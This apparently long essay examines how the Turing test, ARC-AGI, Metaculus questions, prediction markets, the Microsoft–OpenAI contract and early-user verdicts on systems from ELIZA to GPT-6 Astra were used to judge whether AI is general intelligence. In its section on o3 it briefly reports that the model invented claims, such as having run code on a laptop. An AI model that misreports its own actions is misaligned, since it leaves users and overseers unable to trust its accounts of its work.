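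Melanie Mitchell had written in *Science* that the Turing test reflects human assumptions more than intelligence, as eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges* reported. Some of this skepticism may be the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. But before these models existed, critics had already complained that the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, rewarded deception. Even Chen and colleagues, who think AGI has arrived, count conversation at this level as only the lowest tier of evidence.

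### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure efficient learning without human judges. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other in every pair. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised answers help little because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

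Chollet published the first version in 2019, and language models did badly on it for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit set by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about 50 cents per puzzle.

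Chollet did not accept that o3's ARC-AGI result made it AGI. He wrote that the benchmark was not an "acid test" for AGI, a warning he said ARC Prize had repeated dozens of times that year. A pass would show that a system could adapt to unfamiliar puzzles of this kind, which was progress because earlier models could hardly solve them. He suggested that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer invent tasks that were easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

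By that standard, each new version of the test is evidence that AGI has not arrived, as long as people find it easy and machines don't. The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that interact or depend on context. Leading models scored in the low single digits at first, but the best score reached 54% by the start of 2026. Forecasters on the website Metaculus later estimated that the highest score before 2027 would be 96.5%. The third version, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal, and their score depends on how many moves this takes compared with people. No leading model reached 1% when the third version was released, but in September ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

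Chollet's standard is sensible, but nobody can use it to answer yes on a particular day. If no one has found a task that separates people from machines, either no such task exists or designers have not thought of one yet.

Calling the puzzles "easy" also involves some judgement. ARC Prize gives human performance on the second version as 100%, because at least two people solved each puzzle. The testers were members of the public, paid a fee plus a small bonus for each puzzle they solved, and their average score was about 60%. A model that scores 80% therefore beats the average tester but falls short of the official human score.

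### A forecasting question with four criteria

Metaculus lets people forecast events and rates them for accuracy. One of its users, Anthony (2020), opened a question in January 2020 that has become a common reference point for predictions about AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date on which somebody publicly announces a single system that can do all of the following:

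- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

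An earlier wording applied these criteria to "an artificial general intelligence", without "weakly". The question describes all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person, although one is an exam score that three-quarters of students fail to beat.

The system has to be unified, to rule out a bundle of separate programs that each do one of the tasks. According to the wording recorded in Matuschak's notes, a unified system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays a game.

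In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the exam, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. GPT-3 also scored only about 78% on Winogrande, the question's example dataset, according to OpenAI's own paper on the model.

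It is also doubtful whether the Turing test criterion has been met. Metaculus's administrators looked at transcripts from the Loebner Prize and decided that the criterion required an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and paid members of the public, who mostly made small talk. Careful readers also disagreed about which of the four criteria would be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test would be the hardest, because it is the only one in which somebody is actively trying to make the system fail.

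Even if a company already had a model that could meet every criterion, the question would stay open until someone connected the model to the game, showed that it learned to play within the time limit, put the same model through a strict Turing test and published the results. AI companies have little reason to do this. *Montezuma's Revenge* was once a famous challenge for game-playing programs, but success at it would hardly help to sell a chatbot now, and the last Loebner contest took place before the question opened. Metaculus needs public evidence to resolve a question, so a criterion that nobody has tested keeps it open just as one that no system can meet would. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's account of trying OpenAI's computer-using agent on games, describes the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020 but kept open by the Atari criterion.

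The criteria might also admit a system that is not general. A company could train one model specifically on exam problems, pronoun puzzles and the Atari game. It would be a single system and might meet those three criteria, but it could be poor at almost everything else.

### Why the forecast moved later

The median forecast first moved much closer, then moved back. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. In July 2025 the median on Metaculus was 2 May 2027, and in August it was in April 2027. By October 2025 the median for Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. The median on Metaculus was 23 June 2028 in June 2026, and by late July it was in August 2028. AI systems improved a great deal between July 2025 and July 2026, so it may look as if forecasters had raised their standards or lost confidence.

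However, much of the slippage comes from time passing without a resolution. In July 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 28 December 2025, a 50% chance before 2 May 2027 and a 75% chance before 9 May 2030. The question did not resolve by the December date, which rules out the first 25%. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median falls where the old forecast had reached 25 + 37.5 = 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between the old 50% and 75% dates, that point is in early November 2028.

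Forecasters could therefore have moved the median by a year and a half without changing their minds about the technology. Assuming an even spread probably makes the calculated date somewhat too late, since forecasts like this tend to put less probability on later dates. Even so, the actual median in June 2026 was earlier than the calculated date, which suggests that progress, if anything, was moving the median earlier, partly offsetting the delay from the lack of a resolution. Later in 2026 the date on Metaculus moved earlier again, to 3 September 2027.

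All these dates are forecasts of when Metaculus will accept that somebody has demonstrated the four abilities. It is unclear how many forecasters have read the full resolution criteria, and those who haven't may be giving a date for their own idea of AGI.

### Bets on what OpenAI will say

Some forecasting questions use no test and ask only whether a company claims to have achieved AGI. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and resolved the question as no. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a market with similar rules. It pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source used to settle it. In April 2026 the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030. In June, traders on another site, Polymarket, put the chance before 2027 at 12%, according to ClearMarket's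 *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

Settling these bets doesn't require examining a model, but it may require interpreting a statement. In September 2026, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", which came close to announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI without quite saying so. One trader could argue that his words count because he was speaking as the company's president at an official launch. Another could point out that he left it to people in a couple of years' time to say when AGI was created.

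ClearMarket notes that the Polymarket question relies on several sources and has no way to decide between them if they conflict. An approved user proposes an outcome, and it stands unless someone disputes it. A careful trader would therefore estimate how other people will read OpenAI's statements, which is a different skill from estimating what its models can do.

OpenAI also controls the timing of any announcement. Until recently, a contract gave it a financial reason to care about the date.

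### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through the companies' public statements and notes that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter is too vague for a contract that depends on it.

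The companies seem to have made the definition of AGI more concrete by tying it to profit. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

Applying this rule still requires judgement, because OpenAI's systems need only the "ability" to earn the money, and someone would have to predict how much they could earn. Profit also depends on things other than intelligence. If three companies built equally capable systems and competed on price, they might all make less than $100 billion, while a company with a narrow product and no competitors might make that much.

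Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). This fits the reported threshold if OpenAI judged whether its systems could earn that much. OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration, which it could have used to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and gained from every year that AGI stayed undeclared. Fortune says Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

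OpenAI gave up this power in exchange for Microsoft's consent to restructure as a for-profit company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that OpenAI could not restructure without that consent, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it failed to do so by the end of 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights would still end with AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel had verified the claim (Microsoft, 2025).

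The date of an AGI declaration still mattered, but less than before. Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and the restructuring also gave it about 27% of OpenAI. If an early declaration had ended the revenue payments, Microsoft would have lost $20 for every $100 OpenAI took in, but its stake in the $20 that OpenAI kept would have been worth about $5.40. Its net loss would have been about $14.60, ignoring tax and any effect on OpenAI's share price. Another term gave Microsoft a reason to prefer an earlier declaration. If it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, it had to accept limits on computing power until somebody declared AGI.

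A panel is a reasonable way to keep an interested party from deciding the question itself, but TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025) pointed out that the companies had not specified who would sit on it. Experts disagree widely about AGI, so the choice of members could have decided the result. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

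Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the deal again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone, which seems right based on the published terms.

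By the time Brockman spoke of the AGI era, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had an obvious contractual reason to hurry or delay a declaration. A declaration could still bring OpenAI attention from customers and investors, and Microsoft, as a large shareholder, would benefit if that attention raised OpenAI's value. A loose phrase at a product launch is harder to refute than a formal claim and probably attracts about as much attention.

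### Agreeing to a rule and accepting its result

Writing a rule in advance stops people from changing it once they have seen the result. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not pick a more convenient pass mark afterwards. Similarly, a trader who loses a bet has to pay even if the question was silly. But traders have agreed to follow the rules, and most people who argue about AGI have not, so a critic who thinks the Turing test measures charm can ignore a pass without losing anything.

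Forecasters doubt that a resolution would settle whether a system is AGI. Metaculus has a second question, with harder criteria, about the first "general AI system", and Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether those criteria are hard enough. When the Metaculus question resolves, the person who set up the bet will look at the system that met the criteria and decide whether they feel comfortable calling it AGI. Traders in this tiny play-money market put the chance that the criteria will turn out to be too weak at 76%.

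The opposite approach is to drop the criteria and let experts decide. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks a panel whether most of its members will agree that AGI exists. Another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, required agreement among "industry experts". One trader said he would like to bet on something like this but couldn't accept that condition, because industry experts are biased.

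## First verdicts on earlier systems and how they held up

Most people who have called a new system AGI did so because something impressed them when they used it, not because it met criteria set in advance. Some of these verdicts are now old enough to compare with what the same people said later and with how the systems look today.

### ELIZA and GPT-3

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that in its best-known form imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's phrases into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, the program might respond with a request to hear more about the family. The term AGI did not yet exist, but some users thought ELIZA understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months,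 yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, since people may want privacy for what they type without thinking that the machine understands it. Weizenbaum predicted in 1966 that the magic would crumble once people learned how such a program worked, and he was mostly right, since hardly anybody now thinks that ELIZA understood its users. But ELIZA's rules were simple enough to explain in a few pages, which is not true of any large language model.

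OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and soon gave selected outsiders access. According to New Savanna's *Surprise! Why it was so easy for executives and VCs to hijack the AI revolution* (2026), these early users saw a breakthrough that nobody had predicted, because OpenAI had simply made the model bigger to see what would happen. Its breadth impressed them. Earlier systems usually needed new training for each task, while GPT-3 could translate, write code or imitate a poet when given a few examples in its input. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote on Daily Nous that July that it showed hints of general intelligence, a much weaker claim than calling it AGI. Sam Altman tweeted that the hype was "way too much".

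Critics replied with examples of failure. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank the mixture and died. Kevin Lacker, a programmer, found that it gave serious answers to nonsense questions, such as how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Another user then showed that GPT-3 would reject many such questions if its instructions allowed it to. The writer Gwern Branwen concluded that samples of a model's output can prove that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. The first negative verdicts could therefore be as hasty as the positive ones.

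Few people called GPT-3 AGI in 2020, but *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) later dated the arrival of AGI to the GPT-3 paper. Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer who has worked with language models since 2016, imagines showing the paper's authors the models of 2026 and has no doubt they would say "This is obviously AGI!" Even if he is right, they would be judging the 2026 models, not GPT-3. Like any early adopters on the first day, they might also think differently after a month of use. Sloan describes his dating as extreme. The more common view is that GPT-3, whose original models OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, was an important step in research.

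### What ChatGPT's first users posted

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave researchers a much larger group of early users to study. For *"I think this is the most disruptive technology"* (2022), Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues collected 10,732 tweets by early ChatGPT users. They used topic modelling, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together, then read tweets on each topic and coded the sentiment by hand. Most users were strongly positive about topics such as software development, entertainment and creativity. Only a small share expressed concern about misuse, mainly in education.

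Viriya Taecharungroj (2023) sorted about 234,000 English tweets from the first month in a similar way, and found that people mostly discussed using ChatGPT to answer questions and to write creative pieces, essays, prompts and code. Christoph Leiter and colleagues (2023) used software to classify the sentiment of more than 300,000 tweets from a period of two and a half months. Joy was the most common emotion, but it declined over time while negative surprise increased. Tweets in languages other than English were less favourable.

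These studies measured enthusiasm, not belief in AGI. A programmer who tweets that ChatGPT will disrupt software development may consider it just a very good tool, and someone who worries about cheating may be more impressed by it than someone who enjoys its limericks. The decline that Leiter's team found also does not show that users were disappointed. The team did not follow the same people over time, so sceptics who arrived later could have produced the whole change.

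In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus argues that ChatGPT never lived up to expectations and that more people are recognising this. He calls himself modestly optimistic about AGI but doesn't think language models will lead to it. He has said much the same since GPT-3, so his own verdict is not an example of early enthusiasm fading.

### GPT-4 and its "sparks"

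People had speculated about GPT-4 for at least a year before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman tried to lower expectations that January by calling the rumours "a ridiculous thing". At the same event, he said people expected an actual AGI and would be disappointed.

A Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck had by then been using an early version of GPT-4 for months. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the team wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but still incomplete version of AGI. The team had access because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, which was also a reason for readers to be cautious about the claim.

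On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck described how he came to this view. The team first tried mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but kept wondering whether the answers were somewhere on the internet. He then asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical documents. The drawing was crude, but it had the horn, tail and legs. Because he was sure that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ, he concluded that the model "really understood something".

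GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn was better evidence than a correct answer to a textbook question. Bubeck's team also deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place. But outsiders could not check what was in the training data. Bubeck did not claim to have a definition of intelligence either, saying "we recognize it when we see it". The researchers told Sequoia the same thing about AGI.

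Bubeck also described GPT-4's failures. In one test he gave it a sum, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, and asked which digit it should change to alter the result in a given way. A person would try the digits in turn and see what happened. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, and its wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, so it went on to justify the mistake. He also thought it misleading to conclude from GPT-4's excellent results in mock job interviews that a company could hire it as an engineer, since interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

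Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that such praise encourages people to trust deeply flawed systems. That risk is a good reason to word a claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could repeat the experiments on the version that Bubeck's team had used, which was a more serious scientific problem. Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), published the same week, reported that scientists did not expect algorithms to surpass people soon.

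That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a stronger claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. Both had long careers at Google and had followed language models for years. They argued that GPT-4 and its rivals were already general in the ways that mattered, because they could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow new instructions. They admitted that the models had many flaws, but predicted that people would one day recognise the models as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now recognise ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

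Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, did not think current models qualified. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month that they lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn quickly from particular events and recall them later. In November, Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of simple grid puzzles modelled on Chollet's, while people solved about 91%. Marcus had argued in September that a language model's answers depend on the exact wording of the question and on what happened to be in its training data. He quotes that passage in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*.

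Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept all of these findings. They held that a system can be general without being good at everything, so they saw a low score on grid puzzles as a flaw in an AGI. Mitchell saw it as evidence that the model lacked ordinary people's ability to form abstractions. Her experiment made it much clearer what GPT-4 could do, but it could not show who was using the term "AGI" correctly.

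A year after GPT-4's release, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it "kind of sucks" compared with what OpenAI needed to build. Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI in October 2024, and Microsoft told Reuters that he wanted to further his work towards AGI. This is consistent with his original claim, since he had called GPT-4 incomplete. Agüera y Arcas still maintained in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with the first large language models, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 27 points out of 100. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025.

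### Tyler Cowen and o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That day the economist Tyler Cowen published *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote. He advised readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said that AGI, like pornography, might be something he knew when he saw it. He did not say how long he had been using o3.

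Cowen explained himself a little more the next day in *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). His examples were questions about why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why the painter David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought even human experts could not answer them as well as o3, and mentioned that he had talked to the person at the centre of the Burliuk market. He conceded that simple questions could trick o3, and said he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

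These questions suited the model because each calls for a short essay that draws on wide reading, which is what language models do best. They also suited Cowen, who knows enough about art markets and economics to tell a good essay from a bad one. But none of them tests whether the model can work on one project for a week, learn from a mistake or avoid errors a child would notice. It is also hard to say what would count as a wrong answer about Bolaño's prose.

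Marcus replied within a day, rather angrily. His best objection was that Cowen never explained why o3 met the bar when earlier models did not. He reported that Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic, had found o3 to be about 87% accurate on a set of additions that a calculator would get entirely right. He also cited Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, which had published many examples of o3 making things up, including claims that it had run code on a laptop.

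Marcus also cited Ethan Mollick as an optimist who had quickly admitted that o3 was not really AGI, or was at best "jagged", but Mollick's own statement was more cautious. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted four days after the release, Mollick said he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems of definition. He thought people could credibly call them "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how we live, but unreliable enough that it often takes an expert to know where they work. Nathan Labenz, who hosted The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, called the release "powerful but confusing".

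Cowen returned to the subject in November 2025, in the yearly review on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025). He said o3's quality was perhaps the year's biggest surprise in AI. "Maybe tongue-in-cheek, but I also meant it," he said about calling it AGI. He added that o3 could not do every job but largely met an older definition of AGI, being as good as human experts. He had softened the claim without withdrawing it. By then, OpenAI had already replaced o3 as ChatGPT's main model for hard problems, less than four months after its release. People who announced AGI in 2026 generally named newer models.

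### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Many programmers used them through coding agents, in which software lets the model read files, write code, run it and correct the errors. Instead of seeing one answer at a time, as in a chatbot, the user of a coding agent may come back after an hour to a working program.

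Sloan's essay, published in early January, did not single out an Anthropic model. He wrote that nobody would ever know exactly when AGI had arrived, but he took the generality of language models as proof that it had. Landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, had each done one thing, while language models could do a vast range of things that surprised even the people who built them. He accepted that they could not act in the physical world and still failed at many tasks with words and symbols. He said they had immediate generality, in contrast to the "eventual generality of a diligent human", who succeeds by persisting.

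Sloan openly gave a tactical reason for his verdict as well. He suspected that companies benefit from a goal that keeps receding, because they can always ask for more money and electricity to reach it. If everyone declared that AGI had arrived, the companies would have to explain what came next. A tactical declaration can still be sincere, as Sloan said his was, but it is harder to treat as a report of what he observed.

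He defended ordinary users' right to make such declarations by recalling his time at Twitter. He says its staff used the platform more than anyone but understood it narrowly, and repeatedly failed to make it comprehensible to newcomers. Likewise, he argues, millions of users with different purposes will discover things about a language model that its makers do not know. This is a good argument for listening to early adopters about what a system can do. It is less persuasive about whether the system is AGI, because finding a new use for it does not establish how many uses a system needs to qualify.

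Sequoia Capital made its own announcement in the same month, defining AGI as the ability to figure things out. Lewis Liu, who builds and invests in AI products, responded with a test in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, a column for the London newspaper *City A.M.* He asked ChatGPT 5.2 and other systems about the crisis over Greenland that was then in the news, and showed them a screenshot of the Wikipedia page about it. Every model called the crisis fabricated, and ChatGPT told him to relax even after he had cited news reports.

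One person's test of one event is limited evidence, and other users may have got better results. But the test is relevant to Sequoia's definition, since a system that rejects sources because they contradict its training has failed to figure something out. Liu still found the announcement useful as a challenge to his own company, and sent it to his co-founders. He objected to the term AGI because he thought it didn't help people judge when to trust these systems. He preferred "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", though "narrow" is an odd word for software that can redraft a contract and also discuss Greenland, even if it does the latter badly.

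*AGI is Here* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared a little over two weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Its author, Gordon, writes code with these models every day and says he has taken part in discussions about AGI for 25 years. He tried to apply the standard he would have given in 2018, that an AGI should be able to think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thought the models obviously met the first three criteria. On the fourth, he blamed most failures, such as being unable to make a peanut butter sandwich, on the harness. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label.

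Gordon sensibly used an old standard to avoid moving the bar, but he reconstructed it in 2026, after he had seen the models. His criteria are also easy to meet, because a "meaningful attempt" need not succeed. One commenter pointed out that he had given no examples for the first three criteria. Another said that AGI can mean many things and preferred to ask whether AI was "transformative", with thresholds such as replacing a junior office worker. They thought current models were not close to any of these thresholds, mainly because the models needed help after about 12 hours' worth of human work and had only limited ways to keep learning. Gordon replied that he was "freaking out" and was not trying to make a rigorous argument.

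Further down, a reader complained that the models could not follow clear, numbered instructions for extracting sections from books and reformatting them. He was using Gemini 3.1 in Google's AI Studio, which was not one of the two models Gordon had written about. Gordon explained that he gives his agent several hundred lines of standing instructions and then a prompt of a few hundred words. The reader suggested that what Gordon had mistaken for an AGI was a language model together with a LessWrong user who patiently steered it, though both men may have described their experience accurately.

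Later in 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Joe Rogan in an interview that AGI had arrived about three months earlier, according to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026). He said GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 were "as smart as a person". Google had released Gemini 3 in November and Anthropic Opus 4.6 in February, so it is unclear what happened three months before the interview. By September people were arguing about GPT-6 Astra instead.

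### When the system changes after its release

Some verdicts stop fitting a system because the company has changed it. Bubeck said in a talk at MIT that GPT-4's unicorns got worse as OpenAI trained the model to be safer, so people who tried to reproduce his drawing after the release were testing a different version. The o3 that Cowen used in April 2025 was also different from the preview that had done so well on Chollet's puzzles in December. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, which tested the released model at its medium setting. It scored 53% on the first version of the puzzles, compared with 75.7% or more for the preview.

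A fault can also distort first impressions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. Altman said the next day that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A user with a hard question might have received an answer from the faster, weaker model without knowing it. That user could fairly have called GPT-5 a disappointment on the first evening and impressive a week later.

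Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured slower changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse took these results as confirmation.

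The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that this conclusion was too simple. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. Much of the code failed only because the June version put formatting marks around it, which a user could delete. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime, and on this new test accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. Users were right that GPT-4 behaved differently, and some of their old prompts had stopped working, but the tests did not establish that the model had become less capable overall.

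### Whether the claimants changed their minds

The table compares the main positive verdicts and what happened to them.

| Claimant and system | Use before the verdict | Main proof | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, GPT-4 | Months | Novel tasks, such as the unicorn | Joined OpenAI to work towards AGI |
| Agüera y Arcas, first large language models | Years of work in the field | Range of topics and tasks | Unchanged after three years |
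| Cowen, o3 | Not stated | Answers to essay questions | Softened but kept after seven months |
| Gordon, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | Just over two weeks | Work he could delegate | Claim only eight months old |

None of the first three simply took the claim back, and Marcus was equally consistent on the other side. But general opinion seems to have shifted considerably over the same period. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says that expectations of AGI within a few years spread quickly through the AI world after o1 and o3, faded in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026. These expectations were forecasts rather than verdicts on a released system. Such swings can happen even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because optimists have more to say after a good release and sceptics after a bad one.

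A commenter on Gordon's post revised his verdict most clearly. He had thought Opus 4 was broadly competent because it planned so well when it wrote code. Then he gave it tasks a little outside that area, and it became confused. He concluded that its ability to monitor its own work was real but confined to a few fields, and he expected Opus 4.6 to have the same limitation to a lesser degree. His standard apparently stayed the same, but his estimate of the system fell as he tried a wider range of tasks. Cowen, by contrast, had already conceded on the second day most of what he later learned about o3.

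A few cases cannot show which pattern is more common. These people are known because they said something vivid to a large audience, and "I know it when I see it" is easier to remember than a careful list of strengths and weaknesses. Someone who tried o3 for an afternoon and thought it was quite good left no record. People who announce AGI and later feel foolish also have a reason to keep quiet, so more of them may have changed their minds than have said so publicly.

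Silence in a comment thread may not mean agreement, either. Gordon took the response to his post as a sign that most readers agreed. One reader then wrote that he completely disagreed but had stayed quiet because he had no interest in debating it. He suspected this was common. Several of the best-known claims about AGI also came from people and firms with money or careers tied to AI, including Sequoia, Andreessen and the researchers at Microsoft and Google. Their claims are a poor guide to what early adopters in general believed, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

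### When a dispute is over

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that disputes over a technology can end without anyone having proved anything. They observed that the groups for whom a device matters may each see a different device, which they called interpretative flexibility. Young athletic men in the 1870s admired the high-wheeled bicycle as a test of daring, while many women and older men saw a machine that would throw them over the handlebars. Closure comes when the groups regard the problem as solved and stop arguing.

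They described two ways this can happen. In rhetorical closure, somebody persuades people that the problem has gone away, as advertisers tried to do by declaring a particular bicycle almost perfectly safe. In closure by redefinition, a device comes to solve a different problem. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it. When bicycles with air tyres started winning races, the cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, and the argument about vibration stopped mattering. The modern form of the bicycle took about 19 years to settle.

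A historical verdict on AGI would be a closure of this kind. ELIZA has one, because no sizeable group still argues that the program understood people. That verdict came about largely through explanation, so it is also well supported. Opinion has nearly closed on the view that GPT-3 was not AGI, though Sloan and Agüera y Arcas are trying to reopen the question. Ronald Kline and Pinch (1996) showed that such attempts can succeed even for a familiar machine, in a study of American farmers who began using cars to power washing machines and farm equipment.

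There is no historical verdict yet on the systems of 2025 and 2026. Investors, programmers, cognitive scientists and company executives still judge them differently, and the oldest of these disputes is less than two years old. Sloan's proposal that everyone declare AGI to be here would be a rhetorical closure if it worked. The disputes could also end through redefinition, for example if customers came to care only about how many hours an agent can work unsupervised, rather than whether it is general.

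The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that this approach pays attention to the groups that took part in a dispute and overlooks people who were affected but had no say. A settled opinion about AGI could likewise reflect which companies and commentators were loudest. The dispute over a particular model may also never reach closure. The bicycle stayed on the market while people argued about it, but OpenAI replaced o3 after only a few months, and most people stopped arguing about whether it was AGI without agreeing on an answer.

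## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and a month later people were still arguing about whether it was artificial general intelligence. The earlier argument over o3 had faded after OpenAI replaced that model. The dispute over Astra is unusually easy to follow because so many people wrote down their verdicts on the first day, although many of them could not yet have used the model.

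### What OpenAI claimed

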